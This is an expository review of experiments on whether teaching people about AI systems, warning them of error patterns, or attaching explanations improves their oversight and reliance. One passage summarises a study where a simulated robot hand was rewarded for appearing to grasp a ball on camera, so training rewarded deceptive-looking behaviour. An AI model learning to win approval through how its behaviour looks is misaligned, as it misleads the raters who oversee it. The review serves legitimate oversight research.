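To find out whether information about AI changes how people use it, researchers have to randomly assign who receives the information. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with short videos about language models. One video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and a third presented them as companions. A fourth group saw no video.

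In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 people then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The difference came from cognitive and emotional capacities, since hardly anyone thought a model could get tired. People who saw the companion video believed models had more of a mind, but they trusted the models' outputs less (4.31) than people who saw the tool video (4.77).

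The second experiment, in August 2025, tested reliance. Each of 604 people answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Half also contradicted themselves, for example by stating that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have completely banned diving there.

The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacity to language models, but overall reliance barely changed. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76% of the time with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. These differences are small enough to be chance. People also did not agree with Theta more when it was right.

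The machine video did affect how people responded to answers that contradicted themselves. All the groups agreed less with these answers, but the drop was largest among people who had seen how the models work. They agreed with 57% of them, compared with an average of 62% across all four groups. Allison Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

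This kind of vigilance would not have improved scores in the experiment, because Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones. It might help in ordinary use, where a contradiction is more likely to mean that something is wrong. It would not help anyone catch a false answer that is fluent and consistent, such as the invented cases in Schwartz's brief.

Longer teaching could have larger effects, but here too the results differ. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy teaching improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It cites *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), whose title gives its result.

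### Why measures of AI literacy disagree

People who knew more about AI showed less automation bias in the cadet study, were less willing to use AI in the marketing studies and were more overconfident in the logic experiments. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different kinds of knowledge and behaviour.

| Study | What counted as knowledge | What it was compared with | Assigned at random? |
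|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Mostly exposure to AI, plus two quiz questions | Changing an answer after advice | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | Exposure, experience and the quiz, weighted equally | Following wrong advice | No |
| Tully and colleagues | Mostly tests of 17 or 25 questions | Willingness to use AI, or past use | No |
| Aalto University | People's view of their own AI literacy | Accuracy in judging their own results | No |
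| Allison Chen and colleagues | A video of under five minutes | Beliefs about models, and agreement with their answers | Yes |

Only the videos provide causal evidence about the effects of information on AI in general, and they changed beliefs more than behaviour. The other findings are all correlations: the curve, the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, the greater willingness of people who know less, and the overconfidence of people who consider themselves literate. Even a carefully designed test of AI knowledge also measures other things. In one of the studies by Tully and colleagues, scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. AI knowledge still predicted how much people used AI after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but without such an adjustment, what looks like an effect of AI literacy could easily be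 an effect of a good education.

Self-ratings are a poor substitute for tests, given the gap between confidence and scores in the Rutgers survey. A company that asks its staff how well they understand AI could end up choosing the most confident people to supervise a system. Exposure is no better a measure, because someone can read about AI every day without learning why a chatbot invents a reference.

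Even a good test of general AI knowledge would not measure what participants in the aircraft task most needed to know. The researchers had decided at random when the AI would be wrong, so understanding machine learning could not help participants predict its errors. At most, general knowledge could have prompted them to look at the picture again, and they would then have needed to know which wings and tail belonged to which side. Real systems do have patterns of error, such as those of a sepsis model that scores patients before their blood tests are back, but a nurse would not learn about that pattern from knowing what "supervised learning" means.

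## Does learning how a particular system works improve oversight?

To test whether knowledge of a particular system helps, some researchers have explained to people how it works inside. Others have told people where a system makes mistakes, or let them find out by using it. Both approaches have helped in some experiments and failed in others, and the failures show fairly clearly what people need to learn.

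### Learning how a device works

The classic evidence that knowing how a system works helps people operate it comes from *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (1984). The psychologists David Kieras and Susan Bovair taught people to operate a control panel. One group memorised the procedures. Another learned how the device behind the panel worked before memorising the same procedures. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them better, and was far more likely to find a shortcut when a procedure contained unnecessary steps.

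Kieras and Bovair then looked at which part of the explanation had helped. People benefited from knowing how the controls connected to the parts inside, because this let them work out which switch to use. General principles and descriptions of the components made little difference. An explanation of the workings was useful only if people could infer what to do from it.

Their device always behaved as the explanation implied, so nobody had to catch a mistake. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Todd Kulesza and colleagues came closer to AI by teaching some users of a music recommender how it chose songs. The users whose understanding improved most were also the most likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. This is a correlation, since researchers can't randomly assign how much a person learns. Music is also an easy case for oversight because a listener knows at once whether a recommendation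 is bad, while a doctor may not know for days whether a risk score was wrong.

Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood how the system worked were better able to override its unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to use the controls.

### A writing assistant with planted errors

Rismani and colleagues expected the same to hold for an AI writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who had written job applications before but knew little about such assistants, and gave each up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When participants pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text, and they could insert one. They could also type instructions, such as to use positive language.

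For every five suggestions the language model produced, the researchers had software pick two at random and tell the model to rewrite each with one spelling or grammar mistake. They chose such mistakes because people can easily recognise and fix them, so one left in the finished letter would suggest that the writer had not looked closely.

Before writing, half the participants watched a 4-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a 9-minute video that also explained how it worked: a language model continues the text in the editor, software filters the results before displaying them, and any instructions go to the model along with the text.

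The longer video did teach people about how the system worked. In a quiz afterwards, 79% of those who saw it knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of those who hadn't seen it. The share who correctly answered that the instructions and the text went to the same language model was 67%, compared with 25%.

Yet the people who understood more wrote letters with more mistakes. Grammarly, a grammar checker, suggested 1.6 corrections per 100 words for the group that had learned only how to use the assistant, and significantly more for the group that had also learned how it worked. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. The table shows other results.

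| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were faulty | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Rating for ease of use (out of 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| Relevance of the letter to the job (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.83 |

The first row amounts to about two faulty suggestions per 300-word letter for one group and three for the other. Only that row has a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.015). The differences in the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty (*p* = 0.084) and in the ease-of-use ratings, after a correction for the number of ratings compared, don't meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at about the same rates, and their letters were equally good in flow and tone.

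Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, and so led people to rely on it too much. That is possible, but both groups noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. Asked whether the suggestions were error-free, they gave average ratings of 1.71 and 2.13 out of 5. If they had inserted suggestions without reading them, about 40% of those they accepted would have been faulty, so both groups were rejecting many of the bad ones. Another possible explanation, the researchers say, is that people who had seen the longer video paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its grammar.

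### How far to trust the result

With only 24 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference from about 0.1 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice, to about 1.25, which would be very large.

A pilot study with eight people had found the opposite of the main study, which had 48. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew only how to use the assistant were faulty, compared with 11% for people who also knew how it worked. The researchers used this result to decide how many people the main study needed. The pilot is too small to outweigh the main study, but the reversal shows how much results can vary in groups of this size.

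The group that learned only how to use the assistant also had more native English speakers (16 of 24, compared with 10 of 24 in the other group). Native speakers may find a wrong verb ending easier to spot. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in faulty suggestions per word became weaker (*p* = 0.073). They report no such adjustment for the main result, mistakes in the finished letters.

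The long video's extra five minutes may also have left people more tired or less attentive, regardless of its content. One quiz result fits this. Everyone who saw the short video correctly rejected the statement that the assistant "does not rely on AI", but only 79% of those who saw the long one did. The researchers think some viewers missed the "not". A third group watching a nine-minute video about something else, such as the history of cover letters, would have shown whether the content or the length made the difference.

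The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and current models rarely make spelling mistakes unless told to. Their errors are more often fluent but false statements, which proofreading can't catch. Knowing that a model composes its citations would have helped Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, much more than it would help someone checking spelling.

The most important limitation is that nothing in the longer video helped people predict the mistakes. The mistakes came from the extra step in which the software told the model to spoil two suggestions, and the video could hardly mention this step without giving away the experiment. Someone who learned that a language model writes likely continuations and that software then filters them would, if anything, expect sentences without mistakes, although the filter removed only duplicates and blocked content.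 Kieras and Bovair's work suggests judging an explanation by whether people can infer from it what to do, and they could not do so from this video.

The experiment is modest evidence that explaining how a system works doesn't by itself make people more watchful, and weaker evidence that it makes them less watchful. It doesn't show that structural knowledge is useless for finding errors, because it gave people none that was relevant.

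### Learning where the errors are

People can also learn a system's error boundary without learning anything about how it works. Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game to test which error boundaries people can learn from experience. They varied when Marvin, the game's AI, was wrong, and hired 25 players for each version.

Players earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules for when Marvin would fail.

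The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered even more. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every object of a certain kind and right about everything else. In two others, it was wrong about only 85% or 70% of those objects, but still right about all the rest. In all three, more players made the best choice as the game went on, and by the end nearly all did. In a fourth version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects of that kind and about 15% of the others. Players barely improved, and only about half made the best choice even late in the game.

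The game's payoffs (4 cents gained for accepting a right verdict, 16 lost for accepting a wrong one) help explain why. Outside Marvin's weak spot in the fourth version, accepting a verdict was still profitable, but only just:

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average

Players lost an average of 13 cents when they accepted Marvin's verdict on the kind of object it was weak on, so the best policy was again to override Marvin on those objects and accept its other verdicts. But a player who had worked this out would still lose 16 cents on about one in seven of the verdicts they accepted, and each loss would look like evidence that the policy was wrong.

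Real systems usually resemble the fourth version. A sepsis model may make more errors about some kinds of patient, but it makes some about every kind. Doctors also rarely get the immediate feedback that players got after every object. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest. If people can't learn from experience where a system tends to fail, someone who has tested it on many cases has to tell them.

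### Telling people where the errors are

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether telling people where an AI does badly helps them work with it. The 225 participants each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying what a satellite image showed, or naming birds. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answer, and a third also saw a short warning whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. For example, they might be told that the AI was only 20% accurate on this type of item, or that it often confused two kinds of bird.

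The AI was a pretence. The researchers decided in advance how many of its answers would be wrong:

| Type of item | Number of items | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 19 |
| First weak group (such as reviews of under 50 words) | 5 | 2 |
| Second weak group (such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks) | 5 | 1 |

The AI was therefore right on 22 of 30 items, or 73%, although participants heard that it was 90% accurate overall.

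People who had the AI and the warnings were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews than people working alone, and about 8 points more accurate on birds. The two groups did not differ significantly on satellite images. People working alone were already about 90% accurate on those, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could not help them much.

These gains are weaker evidence for the warnings than they appear, because they come from comparing people who had both the AI and the warnings with people who had neither. People who had both were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had only the AI in any of the tasks. The warnings helped most clearly with one group of birds, the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people with no AI, because they accepted its mistakes, and adding the warnings reversed that loss.

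The hotel review results show that people can make little use of a correct warning. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who knew that the AI was usually wrong about a group of reviews could give the opposite answer. Doing this for both weak groups and accepting the AI's other answers would have produced 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%. People who saw the warnings still scored below the 73% they would have reached by accepting every AI answer.

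Cabrera and colleagues think that people did not know what to do when a warning appeared. Someone who reads that the AI is 20% accurate on this type of review probably tries to judge the review alone, and people working alone were right only 56% of the time. Advice to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than an accuracy figure. Such advice would be harder for a hospital to give, because a patient's condition usually has more than two possible explanations.

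People who saw the warnings also became more accurate with practice, by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or about 18 points between the first review and the thirtieth. Accuracy rose about half as fast on birds. Warnings may therefore need some time to take effect, even when people can read them in a few seconds.

People who saw the warnings rated the AI as no less helpful or trustworthy than those who didn't, and they seem to have relied on it somewhat more for ordinary items. The researchers suggest that an AI appears more reliable when its common errors are confined to groups that people can recognise. If so, warning people about a specific weakness need not make them suspicious of the AI's other outputs, as a general awareness that "AI makes mistakes" may.

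The kind of error also matters. A collision warning system for drones can sound when there is no danger (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is (a miss). Even if two systems are equally accurate, an operator may need to double-check the alarms of one and the silences of the other. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found misses and false alarms affect people's behaviour differently, but that it was unclear whether this was because one kind of error is easier to notice or because it damages trust more.

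Researchers still know little about how people cope with different patterns of error. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a human factors paper, notes that few studies have compared these patterns.

### When an update moves the errors

What people have learned about a system's errors can become wrong as soon as developers replace the model, which they often do. A companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), showed that an update can make the AI more accurate but reduce the accuracy of the team of person and AI. This happens when the new version makes errors in cases where people had learned to trust the system.

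In the earlier example of 800 routine and 200 unusual cases, the person is right 80% of the time and has learned to override the AI in the unusual cases. Suppose an update makes the AI much better at unusual cases but somewhat worse at routine ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases the AI gets right (of 800) | 784 | 740 |
| Unusual cases the AI gets right (of 200) | 116 | 190 |
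| Accuracy of the AI alone | 90% | 93% |
| Accuracy if the person overrides the unusual cases | 94.4% | 90% |

The AI improves by three points, but the team gets worse by more than four because the person now overrides the AI in cases where it is right 95% of the time. Telling the person about the change would recover only part of the loss. The new version is more accurate than the person in both kinds of case, so the best policy is to accept everything, which gives 93%, still lower than before the update. The old version made most of its errors in cases that the person could recognise and handle better, while the new one spreads them among routine cases.

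The researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example, the old version got 900 cases right, 784 of them routine and 116 unusual. The new version can still be right on at most 740 of those routine cases and all 116 unusual ones, so the score is at most 856/900, or 95%. A buyer could ask a vendor for this figure with every update, since the problem would not be visible from a headline accuracy of 93%.

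Tests on three high-stakes prediction tasks showed that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. The researchers proposed penalizing the new version during training for errors in cases that the old version got right. Developers can adjust the size of the penalty to control how much accuracy they give up for compatibility. They could also follow a simpler suggestion from Cabrera and colleagues and give users a new set of warnings with each new version.

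Knowledge of how a system works may stay useful for longer than knowledge of its error rate. A user who had memorised the hallucination rate of GPT-5.6 Sol had the wrong figure for GPT-6 Astra, but still had good reason to look up every citation, because both models compose their answers in the same way. What people know about a system's workings can also go out of date. When Epic replaced the logistic regression in its sepsis model with decision trees, knowledge of the old weights no longer helped anyone understand the model.

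### When people's beliefs shape the system

A false picture of a system can lead people to make bad decisions. When their ratings are used in training, it can also change the system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early example in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched videos and sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They rated this highly, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

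Lang and Forré describe any behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A rater cares about each feature to some degree, *R*. The behaviour's real worth depends on how far each feature is present, λ, but the rating depends on how far the rater believes it is present, ε:

real worth = Σ λ · *R*

rating = Σ ε · *R*

Suppose grasping the ball is worth 1 point, but the hand only hovers in front of it. Then λ is 0 and the real worth is 0. A rater who is fooled by the camera angle has an ε of 1 and gives 1 point. The error comes entirely from the rater's false belief about what the system did, not from the rater's values.

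They propose estimating what raters believe and interpreting the ratings accordingly. If the developers know that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the rating as praise for grasping instead of hovering. Even in theory, developers can't tell from the ratings which of two features raters value if the raters always believe that the two occur together. The proposal is also still theoretical, and estimating people's beliefs about a complicated task would be much harder than in the example.

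Someone who knows that the system is rewarded for how its behaviour looks on video has a reason to take the simpler precaution of asking for a second camera. An office manager faces the same problem if staff rate an assistant's summaries without opening the original documents, because they can then reward a summary only for looking accurate.

### When process knowledge helps

None of these experiments fairly compares knowledge of the process with knowledge of the errors. Rismani and colleagues planted errors at random, and Cabrera and colleagues invented their AI's answers, so knowing how either system worked could not have helped people predict when it would be wrong. A fairer test would use a real system whose errors result from how it works. One group would learn how it works, and another would get a list of its weak spots. The researchers would then change something, for example by leaving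 an important field blank, and see which group noticed the new errors.

Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to teach people about the system's errors first, then add the facts about its process that predict further errors. Known errors are easier to act on, because a warning about woodpeckers already identifies the cases to check. With a fact about the process, people have to work out which cases it affects, and they may not do so. But it can cover cases that nobody has tested, such as the sepsis patient whose oxygen a nurse forgot to record.

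Instructors can use this to choose what to teach. For each fact about how a system works, they can ask which outputs staff should now doubt that they would have accepted before. Staff who learn that the sepsis model treats a blank oxygen field as room air know to doubt its output when that field is blank. Learning that software filters a writing assistant's suggestions doesn't help them in this way unless they also learn what the filter misses. A fact that doesn't show staff which outputs to doubt is more likely to increase their confidence than their accuracy.

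Even a good prediction helps only if the person has time to review the cases it identifies and the skill to decide them better than the system. In the worked example with the old version of the AI, suppose the person can review only 50 of the 1,000 cases and accepts the AI's output in the rest. If they choose the 50 at random, the expected number of right decisions falls from 900 to 895, because the AI is usually more accurate than the person. If they know to choose unusual cases, it rises to 911. If they have no time to review any, it stays at 900, however well they understand the system.

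## Do explanations attached to each output supply the understanding?

Someone who can review only 50 of 1,000 cases needs a way to choose which 50. Many systems display an explanation beside each output, in the hope that people will notice when an explanation makes no sense and recheck that case. If this worked, people would need little training in advance, because they would learn the relevant part of the process when they needed it.

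### What the common explanations contain

Suppose an insurer's system recommends refusing a claim for water damage. Its screen could explain the recommendation in five ways.

| Explanation | What the claims handler sees | What it tells about the process | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed factors with weights | "Age of pipes: +12. Earlier claims: +7." | How much each input counted | Whether those inputs should count, and whether an important one is missing |
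| Highlighted words or image regions | A coloured patch over a stain in the photograph | Which part of the input affected the output | What the system picked up there, such as rust or a shadow |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier refusals | Which cases the system treats as alike | What makes them alike, and whether those refusals were right |
| Confidence figure | "82%" | How strongly the system favoured this output | Every reason for it |
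| Written reasons | "The stain suggests a gradual leak." | Possibly nothing, since a model's account of itself may not match its computation | The computation |

The listed weights are the whole calculation when the system is a simple formula, but software has to estimate them for a neural network. A widely used method called LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results. This formula describes how the system behaves on inputs close to the original and may be wrong about others.

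Jingyi Sun's PhD thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates three qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did, plausible if it makes sense to people, and useful if it helps them do something, such as decide correctly. Researchers often test highlighted words for faithfulness by deleting them, or by deleting everything else:

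comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence with the full text − confidence with the highlighted words alone

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is negative. If its confidence drops to 40% without the highlighted words but stays at 85% with those words alone, the highlights pass both faithfulness tests. But Sun found that highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily a good guide to whether a model had used the document it was given. The thesis concludes that no single form of explanation is enough for every task.

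*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a plausible explanation can differ from a faithful one. An AI fact-checker rated as false the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as went into building it. One explanation supported the verdict with the fact that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy within three years. Another listed what had affected the model's certainty. A headline denying that a professor had said this about windmills made the model more certain that the claim was false, while a fragment of the same headline that repeated the claim's wording made the model less certain.

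The first explanation is the better argument, but the second may be closer to what the model did. The second also reveals a weakness, since a model that treats quoting a claim as supporting it could misjudge other articles that debunk something. One participant who saw explanations of the second kind found some of them "very contradictory and confused".

The screen also showed a certainty of 31% for the verdict. The researchers had calculated this figure from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probabilities were spread across the verdicts. It can't be the probability that the verdict was right, because with only two possible verdicts, the favoured one should have at least an even chance. A user who didn't know this could easily conclude that the AI was probably wrong.

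### Visible weights and a flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, multiplied each by a fixed weight, and added up the results. Some people saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in how people treated those predictions had to come from the model's presentation.

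The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, people who saw these two weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had learned something about the process. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

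The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although few buyers would pay that much for them in such a small home. Everyone's estimates were too high, but people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment that scaled prices down to a tenth.

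Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants read a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, those who saw the weights did about as well as those who didn't. There was also no gap in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model.

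The researchers had used the weights to find the mistake. They could see that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented the apartment to fit. They had time to study the model and were looking for a case it would get wrong. Participants had the same formula and presumably knew that one person doesn't need three bathrooms, but they were busy estimating prices and mostly didn't connect the two facts.

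### Persuasion and information

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time and people with the AI's help 74.6%, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. People would also have scored higher if they had just trusted the AI more, so the improvement didn't show that they had understood anything.

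Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Also highlighting the words behind the AI's answer did not improve accuracy, which was 88%. Written arguments made no significant difference on the logic questions either.

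These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a small gain on those could cancel out a large loss on the other eight.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations improved accuracy by about 5%. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

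For the logic questions, the researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at a similar length. The presence of a good argument was therefore little evidence that the AI's answer was right. How much a convincing explanation should raise someone's confidence depends on how often wrong outputs have one. The calculation is the same as for the insurer's fraud flags.

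A convincing explanation is evidence that an output is right only if wrong outputs have convincing explanations less often than right ones. Suppose the AI is right 84% of the time and 90% of its right outputs have convincing explanations. If 90% of its wrong outputs have them too, an output with a convincing explanation still has an 84% chance of being right, so the explanation is no reason to be more confident. If only 30% of wrong outputs have them, that chance rises to 94%. Outputs with unconvincing explanations are then right only 43% of the time, so a reviewer who can check only 50 cases could start with those.

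The AI in these experiments was far weaker than current language models, and its explanations came from LIME or from people. Current models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, which probably makes their explanations more persuasive but not more informative.

A study has to include some wrong advice to distinguish explanations that help people think from those that merely persuade them, because both look equally good when the advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but acknowledges that all the advice it tested was correct.

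### Heat maps that showed the fault

Heat maps, which highlight regions of an image, could in principle show that a model relies on the wrong part of a picture. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

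| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps exposed the AI's fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw the heat maps still did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

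Clinicians using the biased model did about 2.3 points better when it came with heat maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than without AI.

Clinicians may have missed the fault because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the viewer has to work out why they matter. Someone who doesn't know that a model might use bone density as a sign of age could assume that a highlighted patch over a bone means the software is imprecise. A short warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, if that was its bias, would have required much less interpretation.

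Heat maps may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. With heat maps added it was 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Explanations for people who distrust the AI

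These experiments mostly concern people who accept too many of an AI system's outputs. Explanations might be more useful to people who reject too many, as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) found among soldiers. The study, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, consisted of two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and tested how it affected decisions to strike.

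Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less ready to approve a strike if an AI system had supplied the intelligence than if human officers had, especially when many civilians might be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although many legal scholars had expected officers to approve whatever such a system recommended. When participants received more detailed information, the gap between the AI and the human officers disappeared.

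According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features promoted more thoughtful evaluations of the recommendations and reduced aversion. This is more encouraging than the results with heat maps, because people apparently did more than defer to the system.

Closing the gap between AI and human sources does not necessarily make reliance appropriate, because participants would have been right to approve fewer of the AI's recommendations if those were worse than the officers'. The decisions were simulated, and soldiers who have to process many real targets under pressure may behave differently. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations. The study does show that explanations can increase acceptance in a group that starts out sceptical, but this is desirable only if the group has been too sceptical.

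### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Defenders of explanations argue that many experiments tested them where they were unlikely to help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of getting the answer right. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it and may accept the output unchecked.

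A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. If *e* is the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches and *k* the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose 10% of an insurance assistant's recommendations are wrong, a check finds 80% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. Checking is then worth $80 per claim, so it doesn't pay if the handler has to spend $100 of working time rereading the whole file. It does pay if the explanation names the clause and page that the recommendation depends on, and reading them costs $5.

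Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route didn't clearly change how often people accepted wrong advice. In the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted wrong advice less often. Checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size alone. A route written as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", didn't help in mazes of any size, since people had to trace it themselves.

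The researchers then made the mistakes even easier to see by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people accepted less wrong advice when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to put into checking, which employers can influence through how much time they allow and what they reward.

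But the maze is a very favourable case, because a route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, whatever method the AI used to find it. Anyone who checks the route carefully can spot a wrong exit. A heat map doesn't prove that a patient has pneumonia, and a list of weights doesn't prove that an apartment is worth its predicted price. The argument therefore applies best to explanations that let people verify the answer, such as a quotation they can look up or a calculation they can repeat.

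Warren and colleagues tested something close to this in their fact-checking experiment. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some saw written explanations, and others saw only the verdict and its certainty.

In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies had clicked on links to outside sources. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. Written explanations did not significantly change either figure.

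The written explanations made people check less. Participants without them opened all the evidence more often (83%) than participants with them (55% to 57%). Checking less did no detectable harm in the experiment, where the evidence was one click away and checking was the participants' main task. In an office with hundreds of claims a day, a handler might read the explanation and skip the evidence more often. Checking also has limits. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

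### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Other defenders of explanations accept that people rarely study them, and propose changing the procedure so that people have to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by listing the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others either decided first and could change their answer after seeing the advice, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

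On average, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these three procedures than when they saw the explanation immediately. They still accepted some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced the problem most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the staff who most need the procedures may benefit least from them.

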